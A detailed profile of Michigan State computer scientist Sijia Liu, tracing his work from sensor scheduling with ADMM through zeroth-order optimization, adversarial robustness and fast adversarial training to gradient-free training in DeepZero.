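# Sijia Liu: career and research, from Syracuse University to the OPTML lab at Michigan State

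## Liu's career in outline and the doctorate at Syracuse

Sijia Liu is a computer scientist at Michigan State University, where he leads the Optimization and Trustworthy Machine Learning (OPTML) group. Much of his recent work is on machine unlearning, changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data, knowledge or behavior while keeping its other abilities. He came to this from electrical engineering. His early papers are about wireless sensors with small batteries, and in most of them he studies how to get a good answer from as few working parts as possible, much the same question he later studied in neural networks.

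In his CV of April 2026, Liu gives these degrees and posts:

- 2008: bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, Xi'an Jiaotong University, China
- 2011: master's degree in electrical engineering, Xi'an Jiaotong University
- 2016: PhD in electrical and computer engineering, Syracuse University
- 2016–2017: postdoctoral research fellow, University of Michigan, Ann Arbor
- January 2018 – December 2020: research staff member, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab
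- January 2021 – June 2025: assistant professor, Michigan State University (and, since October 2021, affiliated professor at the MIT-IBM lab)
- July 2025 onward: associate professor, Michigan State University

Two of these dates are uncertain by a few months. Syracuse's dissertation repository gives May 2016 for the doctorate, Liu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) and his CV of July 2024 give March 2016, and the 2026 version gives September 2016. The Michigan post begins in July 2016 in the two older CVs and in October 2016 in the newest. His current title also varies slightly between sources. Michigan State University's profile *Sijia Liu* lists him as Red Cedar Distinguished Professor, while Schmidt Sciences' profile *Sijia Liu* lists him as Red Cedar Distinguished Associate Professor, which fits the rank in the CV.

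### Two advisors

Liu won a first-class award in China's National Mathematics Olympiad in 2004, which exempted him from the national college entrance examination. He majored in automation and wrote a master's thesis on "sensor registration for multi-target tracking", a problem in information fusion, which combines information from different sources into a single result. One of the field's pioneers taught at Syracuse.

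Liu's first advisor was Pramod Varshney, who had been on the Syracuse faculty since 1976 and a Distinguished Professor since 2007, according to Syracuse University's *Pramod K. Varshney*. When Varshney received an honorary degree from Drexel University, Syracuse University wrote that his *Distributed Detection and Data Fusion* (1997) was the first book on its topic. In 2012, a year after Liu arrived, the IEEE gave Varshney its Judith A. Resnik Award. Moone (2012), in *Alumnus Pramod Varshney receives Judith A. Resnik Award*, credited his methods with helping wireless sensor networks succeed in aerospace, defense and medicine.

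The second advisor, Makan Fardad, had a different background. He wrote his doctoral thesis on "distributed spatially periodic systems" in mechanical engineering at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB, *Makan Fardad*), and had taught at Syracuse since 2008. Wheeler (2018), in *Nangia, Fardad Awarded Promotions, Tenure*, described his research as the analysis and optimization of dynamical networks, such as the power grid, and listed convex optimization among his courses. Judging by the two advisors' fields, Liu's problems came mostly from Varshney's field and his methods mostly from Fardad's, though all three men were authors on the main papers.

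### Which sensors to switch on

Liu's dissertation, "Resource Management for Distributed Estimation via Sparsity-Promoting Regularization", is about networks of cheap sensors used, for example, to measure a temperature field or track a moving target. The sensors send their readings to a fusion center, which combines them into an overall estimate. Batteries and bandwidth are limited, so it would be wasteful for every sensor to report all the time, and someone has to decide which ones should not report.

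In a made-up example, three sensors measure the same number with independent noise, and the variances (the average squared size of the noise) are 1, 1 and 4. Because the noise is independent, the information from the sensors adds up. Each sensor contributes one divided by its variance, which gives 1, 1 and 0.25, for a total of 2.25. The error variance of the best weighted average is 1/2.25, or about 0.444. Without the third sensor, the total is 2 and the error variance is 0.5, so including that sensor reduces the error variance by about 0.056. If the penalty for running a sensor is larger than that, in the same units, the network does better with the third sensor switched off. Switching off one of the two remaining sensors would double the error variance from 0.5 to 1, so it would make sense only if the penalty per sensor were above 0.5.

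The weights in the average are 0.444, 0.444 and 0.111 with all three sensors on, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 with the third one off. Turning a sensor off has the same effect on the estimate as giving it zero weight, and Liu built much of the dissertation on this equivalence.

Liu, Fardad and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Periodic Sensor Scheduling in Networks of Dynamical Systems*, applied the idea to quantities that change over time. At each time step, their estimator predicts the sensors' readings, then corrects its estimate by the difference between the actual and predicted readings, multiplied by a "gain" matrix. Each column of that matrix corresponds to one sensor. If a column contains only zeros, that sensor's reading has no effect, so the sensor can be off. Choosing a few sensors therefore means finding a gain matrix with few nonzero columns. This is a form of sparsity, which means that most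 entries of a solution are zero.

The obvious way to save energy is a hard limit, say five active sensors at a time. Liu instead put a price on each activation and minimized a sum:

estimation error + γ × (number of nonzero columns)

Here γ sets the penalty for using sensors. At γ = 0 there is no penalty, and as γ grows, fewer sensors are active. Trying a range of values shows the trade-off between accuracy and energy use. The 2013 paper kept one hard limit alongside the penalty, a cap on how often any single sensor could report in one period of the schedule. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Liu used a penalty that discourages repeated selection of the same sensors, since the most informative sensor would otherwise run out of power first.

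### Splitting the problem with ADMM

The sum above is a loss, which in machine learning is a number measuring a model's error. Here it also includes a term for energy use. The usual way to reduce a loss is to follow its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each variable. This works for the estimation error but not for the count of nonzero columns, because the gradient of the count is zero almost everywhere and so gives no direction to move in. Shrinking a column from 1 to 0.001, for example, doesn't change the count, which drops by one only when the column reaches exactly zero. Trying every schedule is also infeasible, because ten sensors over ten time steps allow 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰.

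To get around this, Liu used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard optimization problem into easier ones and solves them in turn. The algorithm keeps two copies of the gain matrices, one for the estimation error and one for the count. The first step adjusts the error copy with a gradient-based method, making the estimate accurate while keeping this copy close to the other. The second step adjusts the count copy, using a formula that gives the exact answer. For each sensor, it keeps the largest columns, up to the cap on reports, and sets a column to zero if it is too small to outweigh the penalty γ. The third step updates the multipliers, a running tally of the disagreement between the copies, which pushes them together in the next round.

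ADMM is not guaranteed to find the best schedule for a problem of this kind, or even to converge, as Liu and colleagues acknowledged. The evidence for it comes from simulations. In the main one, ten sensors monitored a diffusing field at 25 points, with a schedule that repeated every ten steps, and the algorithm converged in about 20 iterations. When activations carried no penalty and each sensor could report only once per period, every sensor reported exactly once. With an activation penalty of 0.15, only two sensors were used, both near the middle. This makes sense because the simulated field is always zero at its edges and the uncertainty is greatest at the center.

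The schedules beat random ones with the same number of activations, by a wide margin when the optimization penalized activations and by less when it did not. Random schedules are a weak baseline, though. Stronger evidence comes from smaller versions of the problem, where an exhaustive search is possible and the method found the best schedule or came close to it. The method also did clearly better than an earlier one that assumed almost no random disturbance in the field, once the disturbance was more than slight. By the paper's estimate, the computing effort for a system with many state variables grows roughly as the cube of their number, compared with a power of 6.5 for the earlier method.

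### When sensors share their noise

Adding the sensors' information, as in the three-sensor example, works only if their noise is independent. Nearby sensors often pick up the same disturbance, which makes their noise correlated. Liu, Chepuri and colleagues (2015), in *Sensor Selection for Estimation with Correlated Measurement Noise*, showed that several earlier treatments of this problem were wrong. A network's noise can be described by a matrix that records how strongly each pair of sensors varies together. The earlier formula inverted this matrix before deleting the silent sensors, when they should have been deleted first, so their noise affected the result.

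The error can be large even with two sensors. If each has noise variance 1, the correlation between them is 0.9, and only the first is on, its information is 1, as it would be without the second sensor. The earlier formula gives 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, which is more than five times the correct value. With a correlation of 0.1 it gives 1.01, consistent with the paper's general proof that the old formula is a good approximation when correlation is weak.

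Liu and his coauthors then derived an exact expression and offered two ways to optimize it. A convex relaxation lets each on-off variable take values in between, solves that easier problem, and uses random draws to convert the solution into a choice of sensors. A greedy algorithm switches on one sensor at a time, choosing the one that helps most at each step. In a simulated network of 20 sensors, the relaxation found the true optimum and the greedy algorithm did slightly worse, but the greedy algorithm requires far less computation for large networks. With 50 sensors, the error hardly fell after the first 20 were on, because neighboring sensors' measurements are correlated and therefore largely redundant. In a target-tracking simulation with 30 sensors, the greedy algorithm picked some sensors close to the target for their strong signal, but spread the active sensors over the area to avoid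 this redundancy.

Overall, stronger correlation in the sensors' noise made the estimates better, because shared noise can cancel. If one sensor reads the unknown number plus some noise, and another reads twice the number plus the same noise, subtracting the first reading from the second leaves the number. Correlation also makes some readings redundant, and a method that assumes independence doesn't account for either effect.

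### Letting sensors talk to each other

Sensors can also save energy by sharing readings with each other before they report. In *Sparsity-Aware Sensor Collaboration for Linear Coherent Estimation*, Liu, Kar and colleagues (2014) let each sensor send the fusion center a weighted mix of its own reading and its neighbors' readings. The weights form a "collaboration matrix", in which a nonzero entry off the diagonal means that one sensor shares its reading with another, and a row of zeros means that a sensor sends nothing to the center. The number of nonzero entries therefore gives the energy used for sharing, and the number of nonzero rows gives the energy used for reporting. Choosing one sparse matrix determines both which sensors share readings and which report to the center.

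Mixing readings averages out some of the measurement noise, so the network needs less transmission energy for the same accuracy. The links also use energy, and those between distant sensors use more. In a simulated network of ten sensors, transmission energy stopped falling significantly once more than 50% of the possible links were in use. The model's assumption that links between sensors add no noise favors collaboration.

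The same paper shows a limit of ADMM. Because the count was hard to work with, Liu and his coauthors first replaced it with a weighted sum of the entries' sizes. They updated the weights every round so that small entries were penalized relatively more and tended toward zero. ADMM then worked well for choosing links alone, but it failed to converge when they tried to choose links and reporting sensors together. One of its two steps kept producing matrices with whole rows of zeros and the other did not, so the two copies never matched. The method converged only after they replaced the difficult constraint with a simpler, stricter one. Its results then came close to those of an exhaustive search on a network of five sensors.

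The dissertation then covers quantities that drift over time and sensors that harvest their own energy, where the network must also decide how much to store. In every part, Liu dropped a simplifying assumption (independent readings, fixed limits, sensors that never communicate) and worked out the consequences. The tests in the three papers are all simulations, so they provide evidence about the algorithms but little about how real hardware would behave.

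### The Doctoral Prize

Liu received Syracuse's All-University Doctoral Prize in 2016. The university gives the prize every year to doctoral students in each of its 11 schools and colleges. Syracuse University's *Graduate Student Awards* lists the criteria as the dissertation's originality, contribution to the field, creativity, methodology, soundness and quality of writing. Liu had also been one of seven finalists for the best student paper at the Asilomar signal-processing conference in 2013, for a paper on target tracking.

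Liu kept publishing with both advisors after he left Syracuse, as his list *Publications* shows. In 2019 he and Fardad were coauthors on a paper about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model get them wrong. In 2020 Varshney coauthored Liu's primer on zeroth-order optimization, a method Liu had taken up at Michigan that estimates the gradient from function values alone.

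## Optimization without gradients and model robustness: Michigan and IBM, 2016–2020

At the University of Michigan, Liu's supervisors were Alfred Hero, in electrical engineering and computer science, and Indika Rajapakse, in computational medicine and bioinformatics. He studied with Rajapakse how human cells change from one type to another, and with Hero he began working on zeroth-order optimization, which held his interest longer. He continued this work at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which he joined in January 2018 and where much of his research was on how easily neural networks can be fooled.

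### How a cell changes type

Biologists can turn a fibroblast, a common connective tissue cell, into a muscle cell by making it produce the protein MYOD1, which switches on other genes. The way the cell's DNA folds also changes, but it was unclear how the folding and the gene activity were related.

For *Genome Architecture Mediates Transcriptional Control of Human Myogenic Reprogramming* (*iScience*, 2018), the researchers activated MYOD1 in human fibroblasts and recorded, at a series of time points, which parts of the genome lay close together and which genes were active. Liu was a joint first author and is listed first, followed by Haiming Chen and Scott Ronquist, a doctoral student of Rajapakse's. In *About Scott Ronquist*, Ronquist writes that the project was novel for its time series and for using network centrality to analyze it.

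Network centrality measures how important each point is to a network. Here the points are stretches of the genome, and two stretches are linked if they are often in contact. The simplest version counts each stretch's links. If stretch A is linked to B, C and D, and those three have no other links, A scores 3 and the others score 1 each. Changes in the scores over time show when the genome is reorganizing.

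The main finding was that the genome's shape changed significantly before the muscle genes switched on. About 32 hours after MYOD1 was activated, the cells went through a critical transition and definitively became muscle-like. This order fits the idea that the folding prepares the genes to switch on, but doesn't prove it, since MYOD1 could be causing both.

Liu probably worked on the analysis rather than in the laboratory. The network methods are close to his training, and he also coauthored, with Ronquist and Rajapakse, a software toolbox for the same kind of data.

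In his CV, Liu lists the best student paper award at the 2017 ICASSP, a large signal-processing conference, for "Ultra-fast Robust Compressive Sensing Based on Memristor Crossbars". Compressive sensing recovers a sparse signal from few measurements, and a memristor crossbar is a grid of electronic components that can do the necessary matrix multiplications in hardware. Michigan State's page lists the award under "ICASSP'16", but the CV specifies the 42nd ICASSP, which took place in 2017, so the CV is probably right.

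### Estimating a gradient from function values

In his dissertation, Liu could write down a formula for the estimation error and calculate its gradient. This isn't always possible. A music service, for example, has no formula for a listener's taste and can only observe how they rate particular songs. In other problems, the formula exists, but calculating its gradient takes too long.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Zeroth-Order Online Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, adapted ADMM to such cases and called the result ZOO-ADMM. Liu wrote the paper with Jie Chen of Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM and Hero. It dates from 2017, around his move, and gives both Michigan and IBM as his affiliations. The algorithm replaces the gradient with this estimate:

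ĝ = [f(x + βz) − f(x)] / β · z

Here f is the loss, x is the current point, z is a random direction and β is a small positive number. The fraction measures how steeply the loss rises along z, and multiplying by z turns that slope into a vector. A single estimate is usually poor because it uses only one direction. Averaging estimates over many random directions cancels the errors, and the average approaches the true gradient as β approaches zero.

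For example, take f = x₁² + x₂² at the point (1, 2), with β = 0.01. The loss there is 5 and the true gradient is (2, 4).

- With z = (1, 1), the loss at the shifted point (1.01, 2.01) is 5.0602. The slope is 0.0602/0.01 = 6.02, so the estimate is (6.02, 6.02).
- With z = (1, −1), the loss at (1.01, 1.99) is 4.9802. The slope is −1.98, so the estimate is (−1.98, 1.98).

Neither estimate is close to (2, 4), but their average is (2.02, 4.00). The remaining error of 0.02 comes from β, and with β = 0.001 it would be 0.002.

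### The cost of many variables

"Online" in the algorithm's name means that data arrive over time, so the loss can change at every step. In each round, ZOO-ADMM calculates two function values, estimates the gradient from them, and runs the ADMM steps much as before. Liu and his coauthors measured its error by average regret, which is how much worse the algorithm did per step than the best fixed solution chosen in hindsight.

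They proved that for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, the regret is at most of order √m/√T, where m is the number of variables and T is the number of iterations. With true gradients, it is of order 1/√T.

The abstract describes this as needing "√m times more iterations", which understates the number required. After the same number of iterations, T, the error bound is √m times larger. Because the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, T has to grow by a factor of m to bring it back to the same level. With 100 variables, leaving out constants, a gradient method reaches an error of 0.1 after 100 iterations, while the zeroth-order method needs 10,000 rather than the 1,000 implied by the abstract.

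Averaging over several random directions in each iteration reduces the number of iterations needed. With q directions, the bound becomes √(1 + m/q)/√T, so 100 directions would cut the 10,000 iterations to 200. But each iteration then requires 101 function values instead of two, so the total rises slightly, from 20,000 to 20,200. Averaging is useful mainly because a computer can calculate the values for different directions in parallel.

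Liu and colleagues tried the method on three problems:

- **Music ratings.** They combined the predictions of 237 models of users' ratings on Yahoo's music service, treating the underlying data as private. ZOO-ADMM matched the best published error after 10,000 iterations.
- **Sensor selection.** This was a version of Liu's dissertation problem, with 100 simulated sensors. The estimates were almost as accurate as with true gradients, and the method became much faster by comparison as the number of sensors grew, because it avoided inverting large matrices.
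- **Cancer survival.** They looked for a small set of genes that predicts how long kidney cancer patients survive. Depending on the penalty for using more genes, the method chose between 19 and 93, and 80% to 92% of its choices agreed with those of an established statistical method.

In all three, the loss is bowl-shaped. Neural networks generally don't have a loss of this shape, so neither the proof nor these experiments showed that the method would work on them.

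### From private data to black-box models

The 2018 paper already mentions another case in which only function values are available: machine-learning models whose predictions are all that outsiders can see. This problem probably led Liu from optimization to trustworthy machine learning, though that is an inference from the papers, not his own account. The same method can handle a listener's unknown taste or a company's undisclosed neural network, and Pin-Yu Chen, who worked with him on ZOO-ADMM, also coauthored several of the robustness papers that followed.

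*A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) put robustness testing first among the method's uses. The test looks for adversarial examples, such as a slightly altered photograph of a brambling that a model misclassified as a goldfinch. Most earlier research had assumed that the tester knows everything about the model, which is called a "white box". With a "black box", such as a commercial image-recognition service, the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

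The primer compares four zeroth-order methods on six photographs. The method that was usually fastest needed between 50 and 7,640 queries to fool the model. Another needed between 540 and 53,300 but changed the photographs far less. The methods therefore can't be compared on queries alone, and six photographs are too few to rank them reliably.

Explaining a model's decision can be very similar to testing its robustness, because the aim in both is to find a small change in the input that changes the output. For a loan application that a neural network had turned down, the method looked for a small set of changes that would have led to approval, which the applicant could use. The applicant would have needed a risk score of 72 instead of 65, accounts averaging 68 months old instead of 52, and three months since the last credit inquiry instead of two.

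Liu and colleagues also described the method's limits. Reducing β improves the estimate only up to a point, because in a real system noise eventually drowns out the small difference between the two function values. The random error from having many variables remains even when β is close to zero. One way around this is to exploit sparsity, which Liu knew well from his sensor work. If the loss depends on only a few of the variables, some algorithms slow down much less as the total number grows. His group at Michigan State later used zeroth-order optimization to train deep networks in the DeepZero project.

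### Optimizing against an opponent

Some problems have two sides with opposite goals. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, wrote them in this form:

minimize over x the maximum over y of f(x, y)

One side chooses x to make f small, knowing the other will choose y to make it large. For instance, someone testing several models at once may want a result that holds even for the model hardest to fool. Liu's coauthors included Mingyi Hong of the University of Minnesota and Una-May O'Reilly of MIT, who later also worked with him on models of computer code.

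The ZO-Min-Max algorithm alternates between one step in x that lowers f and one step in y that raises it, because solving the inner problem completely before every change to x would be slow. In a made-up example, let f = x² + 2xy − y². For any x, the opponent maximizes f by choosing y = x, which gives f = 2x², so the solution is x = y = 0. Suppose we start at x = 1 and y = 0 and move by a quarter of the gradient each time. The first round gives x = 0.5 and y = 0.25, and the second gives x = 0.125 and y = 0.1875. The third overshoots slightly in x, but the values still approach zero. This example uses exact gradients, whereas ZO-Min-Max estimates them, either for x alone or for both variables.

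The estimates make the analysis harder, because an error in x affects the next step in y, which affects the next step in x. Liu and colleagues knew of no earlier convergence rate for black-box problems of this kind. They proved one of order

1/T + 1/b + d/q

where T is the number of iterations, b is the number of data samples per step, d is the number of variables and q is the number of random directions per estimate. Only the first term shrinks as the algorithm runs longer. The other two depend on how much sampling goes into each step, so a user who wants a smaller error eventually has to pay for more function values per step. With 100 variables, the last term is 10 for ten directions and 0.1 for a thousand.

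Unlike the ZOO-ADMM analysis, this one does not require f to be bowl-shaped in x, so it is more relevant to neural networks. It does require f to have a single, well-curved peak in y. It guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small steps no longer help either side, and that point may not be the best solution overall. Adversarial training, which Liu's group later worked on at Michigan State, is also a min-max problem.

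### Choosing a machine-learning pipeline

At IBM, Liu also used ADMM to automate the design of machine-learning pipelines, which typically clean the data, transform them, select useful features and fit a model. Each stage offers a choice of algorithms, and each algorithm has settings, some whole numbers and others continuous. Training and testing the whole pipeline may be the only way to evaluate a combination of algorithms and settings, so this is another computationally demanding black-box problem.

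*An ADMM Based Framework for AutoML Pipeline Configuration* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2019) splits the configuration problem into three parts. The first tunes all the settings as if they were continuous, the second rounds the whole-number settings to allowed values, and the third chooses the algorithms. As in the sensor problem, multipliers push the continuous and rounded copies toward the same values. The split helps because the number of tests a black-box method needs typically grows at a rate between linear and cubic in the number of variables. If the growth is cubic, halving the number of variables cuts the number of tests to an eighth.

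The framework can also enforce black-box requirements, such as a limit on prediction time or a minimum level of fairness. A bank, for example, might want to cap how often its loan model wrongly flags good applicants. Liu and colleagues describe the framework as the first in automated machine learning to handle such constraints explicitly and in general form. It performed best on 50% of the public datasets tested, compared with 27% for Auto-sklearn and 20% for TPOT, two widely used open-source tools. The comparison covered only yes-or-no classification.

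This paper was a finalist for IBM's Pat Goldberg Best Paper Award in 2020. Liu describes it as the key technique behind the automated machine-learning system in IBM Watson Studio, the company's data-science product. In 2019 he received three IBM Outstanding Research Accomplishments, for trustworthy AI, automating the AI lifecycle, and deep learning on graphs.

### A T-shirt and models that read code

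Of the robustness studies, *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) probably got the most attention outside the field. Earlier physical tests had mostly used rigid or still objects, such as glasses frames and stop signs. The team studied whether a pattern printed on a T-shirt could still mislead a person detector when the fabric creased and the wearer moved. Liu was the third author, alongside researchers from Northeastern University, IBM and MIT.

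Against YOLOv2, a widely used object detector at the time, the pattern succeeded in 74% of digital tests and 57% of physical ones. The best earlier physical method succeeded in 18%. The physical success rate was 63% in the first preprint and "more than 60 percent" in Northeastern University's news story, *This T-shirt could make you invisible to deep neural networks*, but this report uses the lower figure from the final version. Xu and colleagues also used min-max optimization to extend the test to two detectors at once.

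Xue "Shelley" Lin, the Northeastern professor on the team, told the university that the ultimate goal was "to design secure deep-learning systems" and that measuring their weaknesses was the first step. The study measured those weaknesses and left fixing them to later work.

In a 2021 study of models that read computer code, Liu and O'Reilly looked for weaknesses and also worked on fixing them. The two were leading a broader effort to make automated programming tools more secure, according to MIT News' *Toward deep-learning models that can reason about code more like humans*. With Shashank Srikant, an MIT graduate student, and others, they tested whether small edits that leave a program working normally could mislead a model. A model that summarizes programs failed a third of the time after one edit and more than half the time after five.

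The researchers then retrained the model on the cases it had got wrong, and it became harder to fool. Liu, a senior author of the study with O'Reilly, told MIT News that besides blocking particular attacks, retraining could help such models "get a better grasp of the program's intent". He called that "an exciting direction waiting to be explored".

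## The OPTML lab at Michigan State: people, funding and optimization research

The OPTML Group, which Liu leads at Michigan State, says on GitHub that its long-term objective is "making AI systems scalable and trustworthy". These goals can conflict because the usual way of making a model robust takes much more computing than ordinary training. One of the group's main projects was to reduce that extra computing. In 2025, Liu told Michigan State University that safe and efficient AI needs "algorithm-data-model tri-design", his term for bringing AI practitioners together with researchers in areas such as optimization theory.

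### Students and collaborators

Yuguang Yao was one of the group's earliest students. He had started his doctorate under other advisors in 2018 and switched to Liu in January 2021, the month Liu arrived. Yao lists several papers in his CV on reverse-engineering adversarial examples, which means using an altered image to infer how someone changed it and which model they wanted to fool. He joined the AI research group of the software company Intuit in December 2024 and finished his PhD in May 2025.

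Yihua Zhang came to the group with a degree in mechanical engineering. He was a joint first author of its papers on fast adversarial training and, with Yao, on pruning, which removes weights from a network. In March 2025, Michigan State University announced that he was one of 24 students worldwide to receive an IBM PhD Fellowship, which came with $40,000. He also took first place that year in the Fitch H. Beach Award, the engineering college's most prestigious prize for graduate research, according to Michigan State University (2025). Jinghan Jia, another of Liu's students, took first place the next year, according to the university's *College recognizes excellence in doctoral research, graduate achievement and research communication*. Jia was a joint first author of a 2023 paper connecting unlearning with sparsity, and then led two papers on unlearning in language models.

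Yimeng Zhang and Aochuan Chen co-led the DeepZero project. Zhang also led research on whether image generators really lose what their developers try to remove. He completed his PhD in 2025 and now works on AI agents at Amazon, according to his website. Chongyu Fan was a joint first author of the paper on SalUn, an unlearning method. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in January 2024, eight months before Fan began his doctorate. He later worked on preventing relearning, the return of removed knowledge after a little further training.

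Several outside researchers have repeatedly coauthored papers with the group. Mingyi Hong of the University of Minnesota, who had worked with Liu on min-max optimization, contributed to the group's adversarial training research and later to a joint paper on relearning. Shiyu Chang of the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked on fast adversarial training and on defending black-box models. Bhavya Kailkhura of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory coauthored Liu's 2020 primer and DeepZero, which his laboratory also helped fund.

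Liu's continuing affiliation with the MIT-IBM lab has involved joint papers, funding and at least one internship. Yao interned there in the summer of 2021 under Quanfu Fan, who had worked with Liu on the adversarial T-shirt.

### Faster adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. For each batch of images, the standard method first searches for the small changes that raise the loss most, then updates the model's weights using the changed images. The search takes several gradient steps, and each takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step. One earlier team used 128 graphics processors (GPUs) for adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

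One solution is to spread adversarial training efficiently over several machines. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, and matched or improved on the best published robustness while training faster. Most of the team worked at IBM, and Liu was the senior author.

The other solution is to reduce the computation the search needs. In 2020, a different group published Fast-AT, which takes only one step per batch. It moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. This is quick, but the results vary from run to run, and training with large changes to the images can cause "catastrophic overfitting", in which robustness suddenly collapses. A later variant, Fast-AT-GA, prevented the collapse with an extra penalty but lost a lot of accuracy on unaltered images when the changes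 were large.

To find out what Fast-AT was actually solving, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, wrote adversarial training as a bi-level problem, an optimization problem that contains the solution of a second one:

minimize over θ the training loss at δ*(θ), where δ*(θ) solves the attacker's problem for those weights

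Here θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the change to an image. A change in θ affects the loss directly, and also indirectly, because the attacker responds to the new weights with a different δ. The full gradient is therefore a sum:

direct effect of θ + (effect of θ on δ*) × (effect of δ* on the loss)

Fast-AT leaves out the second term. The sign of a gradient is +1 or −1 and stays the same under almost any small change in the weights, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Liu had faced the same difficulty when counting active sensors in his dissertation. The omission would do no harm if the attack were perfect, because at the true worst case the attacker has nothing to gain from a further small adjustment. But a single step seldom reaches the worst case, so Fast-AT trains the model as if the attacker wouldn't respond.

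The team's method, Fast-BAT, uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, so the attack changes smoothly with the weights. For example, suppose the loss is (1 − θ)² + θδ and the attacker takes a step of 0.1 times the gradient in δ, giving δ = 0.1θ. At θ = 2, δ is 0.2. Changing θ then affects the loss directly at a rate of 2(θ − 1) + δ = 2.2 and indirectly, through δ, at a rate of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, for a total of 2.4. Substituting δ = 0.1θ into the loss before differentiating gives the same answer. If δ is already at the largest change allowed, the indirect effect is zero, and Fast-BAT accounts for this pixel by pixel.

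The main tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In this table, the limit is the largest change allowed to any color value on a scale of 0 to 255. "Attacked" means accuracy against AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks.

| Method | Unaltered, limit 8 | Attacked, limit 8 | Unaltered, limit 16 | Attacked, limit 16 | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
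| Fast-AT | 82.4% | 41.9% | 44.2% | 12.5% | 23 |
| Fast-AT-GA | 79.7% | 43.2% | 58.3% | 18.0% | 75 |
| Fast-BAT | 80.0% | 45.2% | 68.2% | 18.8% | 61 |

Fast-BAT was the most robust at both limits. At limit 16, it also avoided most of the loss of accuracy on unaltered images, and its results varied much less between runs than Fast-AT's. But Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple alternative, ordinary adversarial training with two steps, which reached 68.0% on unaltered images and 15.4% under attack at that limit. Fast-BAT was about three points more robust than this. It also takes 2.7 times as long as Fast-AT, and its model classified fewer than one in five images correctly under the stronger attack.

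The researchers kept the computation manageable partly by setting one set of second derivatives to zero, reasoning that common networks are close to piecewise linear in their inputs. Including those derivatives changed the accuracies by less than half a point and took about a third longer, so the shortcut seems reasonable. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the method approaches a stationary point or its neighborhood at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, a guarantee that Fast-AT lacked. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) also treated catastrophic overfitting as a bi-level problem.

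### DeepZero: training a network from function values

Zeroth-order optimization had worked well for altering a single image. Training a network this way is much harder because even a small network has hundreds of thousands of weights to optimize. In *DeepZero*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used zeroth-order optimization to train a network from scratch.

They gave up the random directions of Liu's earlier work and changed one weight at a time. For the loss x₁² + x₂² at the point (1, 2), where the true gradient is (2, 4), raising x₁ by 0.01 gives a slope of 2.01, and raising x₂ by 0.01 gives 4.01. The estimate is accurate but requires evaluating the loss once per weight, plus once at the starting point. When both methods used the same number of evaluations on small networks, changing single weights came close to ordinary training in accuracy, and random directions did much worse.

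The main network, ResNet-20, has 270,000 weights, so every update would require about 270,000 evaluations. The team reduced the cost in three ways:

- **Sparsity.** DeepZero estimates the gradient for only 10% of the weights at a time, or about 27,000. Before training, it uses function values to decide what share of each layer to include. It then keeps changing which weights make up that share, so the whole network gets trained.
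- **Reusing results.** Changing a weight in the tenth layer doesn't affect the output of the first nine, so the computer can store that output instead of recalculating it. This halved the training time.
- **Parallel computing.** Each GPU handles its own share of the weights. Most experiments used four GPUs.

The first of these is close to the sensor scheduling in Liu's dissertation, with weights taking turns in place of sensors.

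DeepZero reached 86.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best result reported until then for training without gradients, though ordinary training was still more accurate. On a different, eight-layer network, DeepZero reached 64.1%, compared with 49.9% for Align-ada, a leading method that avoids the usual gradient calculation but needs access to the model's internal structure. But DeepZero took 28 hours, while Align-ada took half an hour. The advantage disappeared when training times were similar. A narrower DeepZero network reached 57.7% in 4.3 hours, and a much wider Align-ada network reached 58.0% in 4.6 hours.

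DeepZero has a stronger case in problems where gradients aren't available. In one test, the owner of an image classifier keeps its details secret, and a defender trains a second network to clean up images before they reach the classifier. The measure was certified accuracy, the share of images for which the answer is correct and provably unaffected by any change to the image up to a given size. For the smallest change tested, DeepZero reached 76.6%, compared with 52.8% for the group's earlier zeroth-order method and 81.7% for training with gradients. In another test, a network learned to correct a coarse simulation of fluid flowing around a rod. Training the network together with the simulator worked better than training it separately on stored data, even though DeepZero could only run the simulator and observe its output.

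### Gradient-free training since DeepZero

*Hierarchical Zero-Order Optimization for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports 74.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 64.1% for DeepZero. The 64.1% matches DeepZero's result on the eight-layer network, so the new method clearly improves on DeepZero for that network, but its accuracy is below the 86.94% DeepZero reached on ResNet-20.

Most research has moved to fine-tuning, which adjusts a large model that is already trained. Ordinary training stores intermediate results from every layer to calculate the gradient. Zeroth-order methods save memory because they don't need these results. In the ICML 2026 position paper *Position*, Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that training from scratch was still mostly limited to small networks. They argued that zeroth-order optimization is "underexplored, not underpowered", and that researchers have focused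 too much on refining gradient estimates over all the weights at once.

Their argument also applies to DeepZero. They want the number of function evaluations to grow more slowly than the number of weights, but with DeepZero's estimator the two grow in proportion. At 90% sparsity, a model with seven billion weights would need 700 million evaluations per update. One alternative is to choose random directions within a much smaller subspace, so that the error depends on the size of the subspace instead of the whole model. On average, this recovers only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, so a poorly chosen subspace would leave out much of what the model needs to learn.

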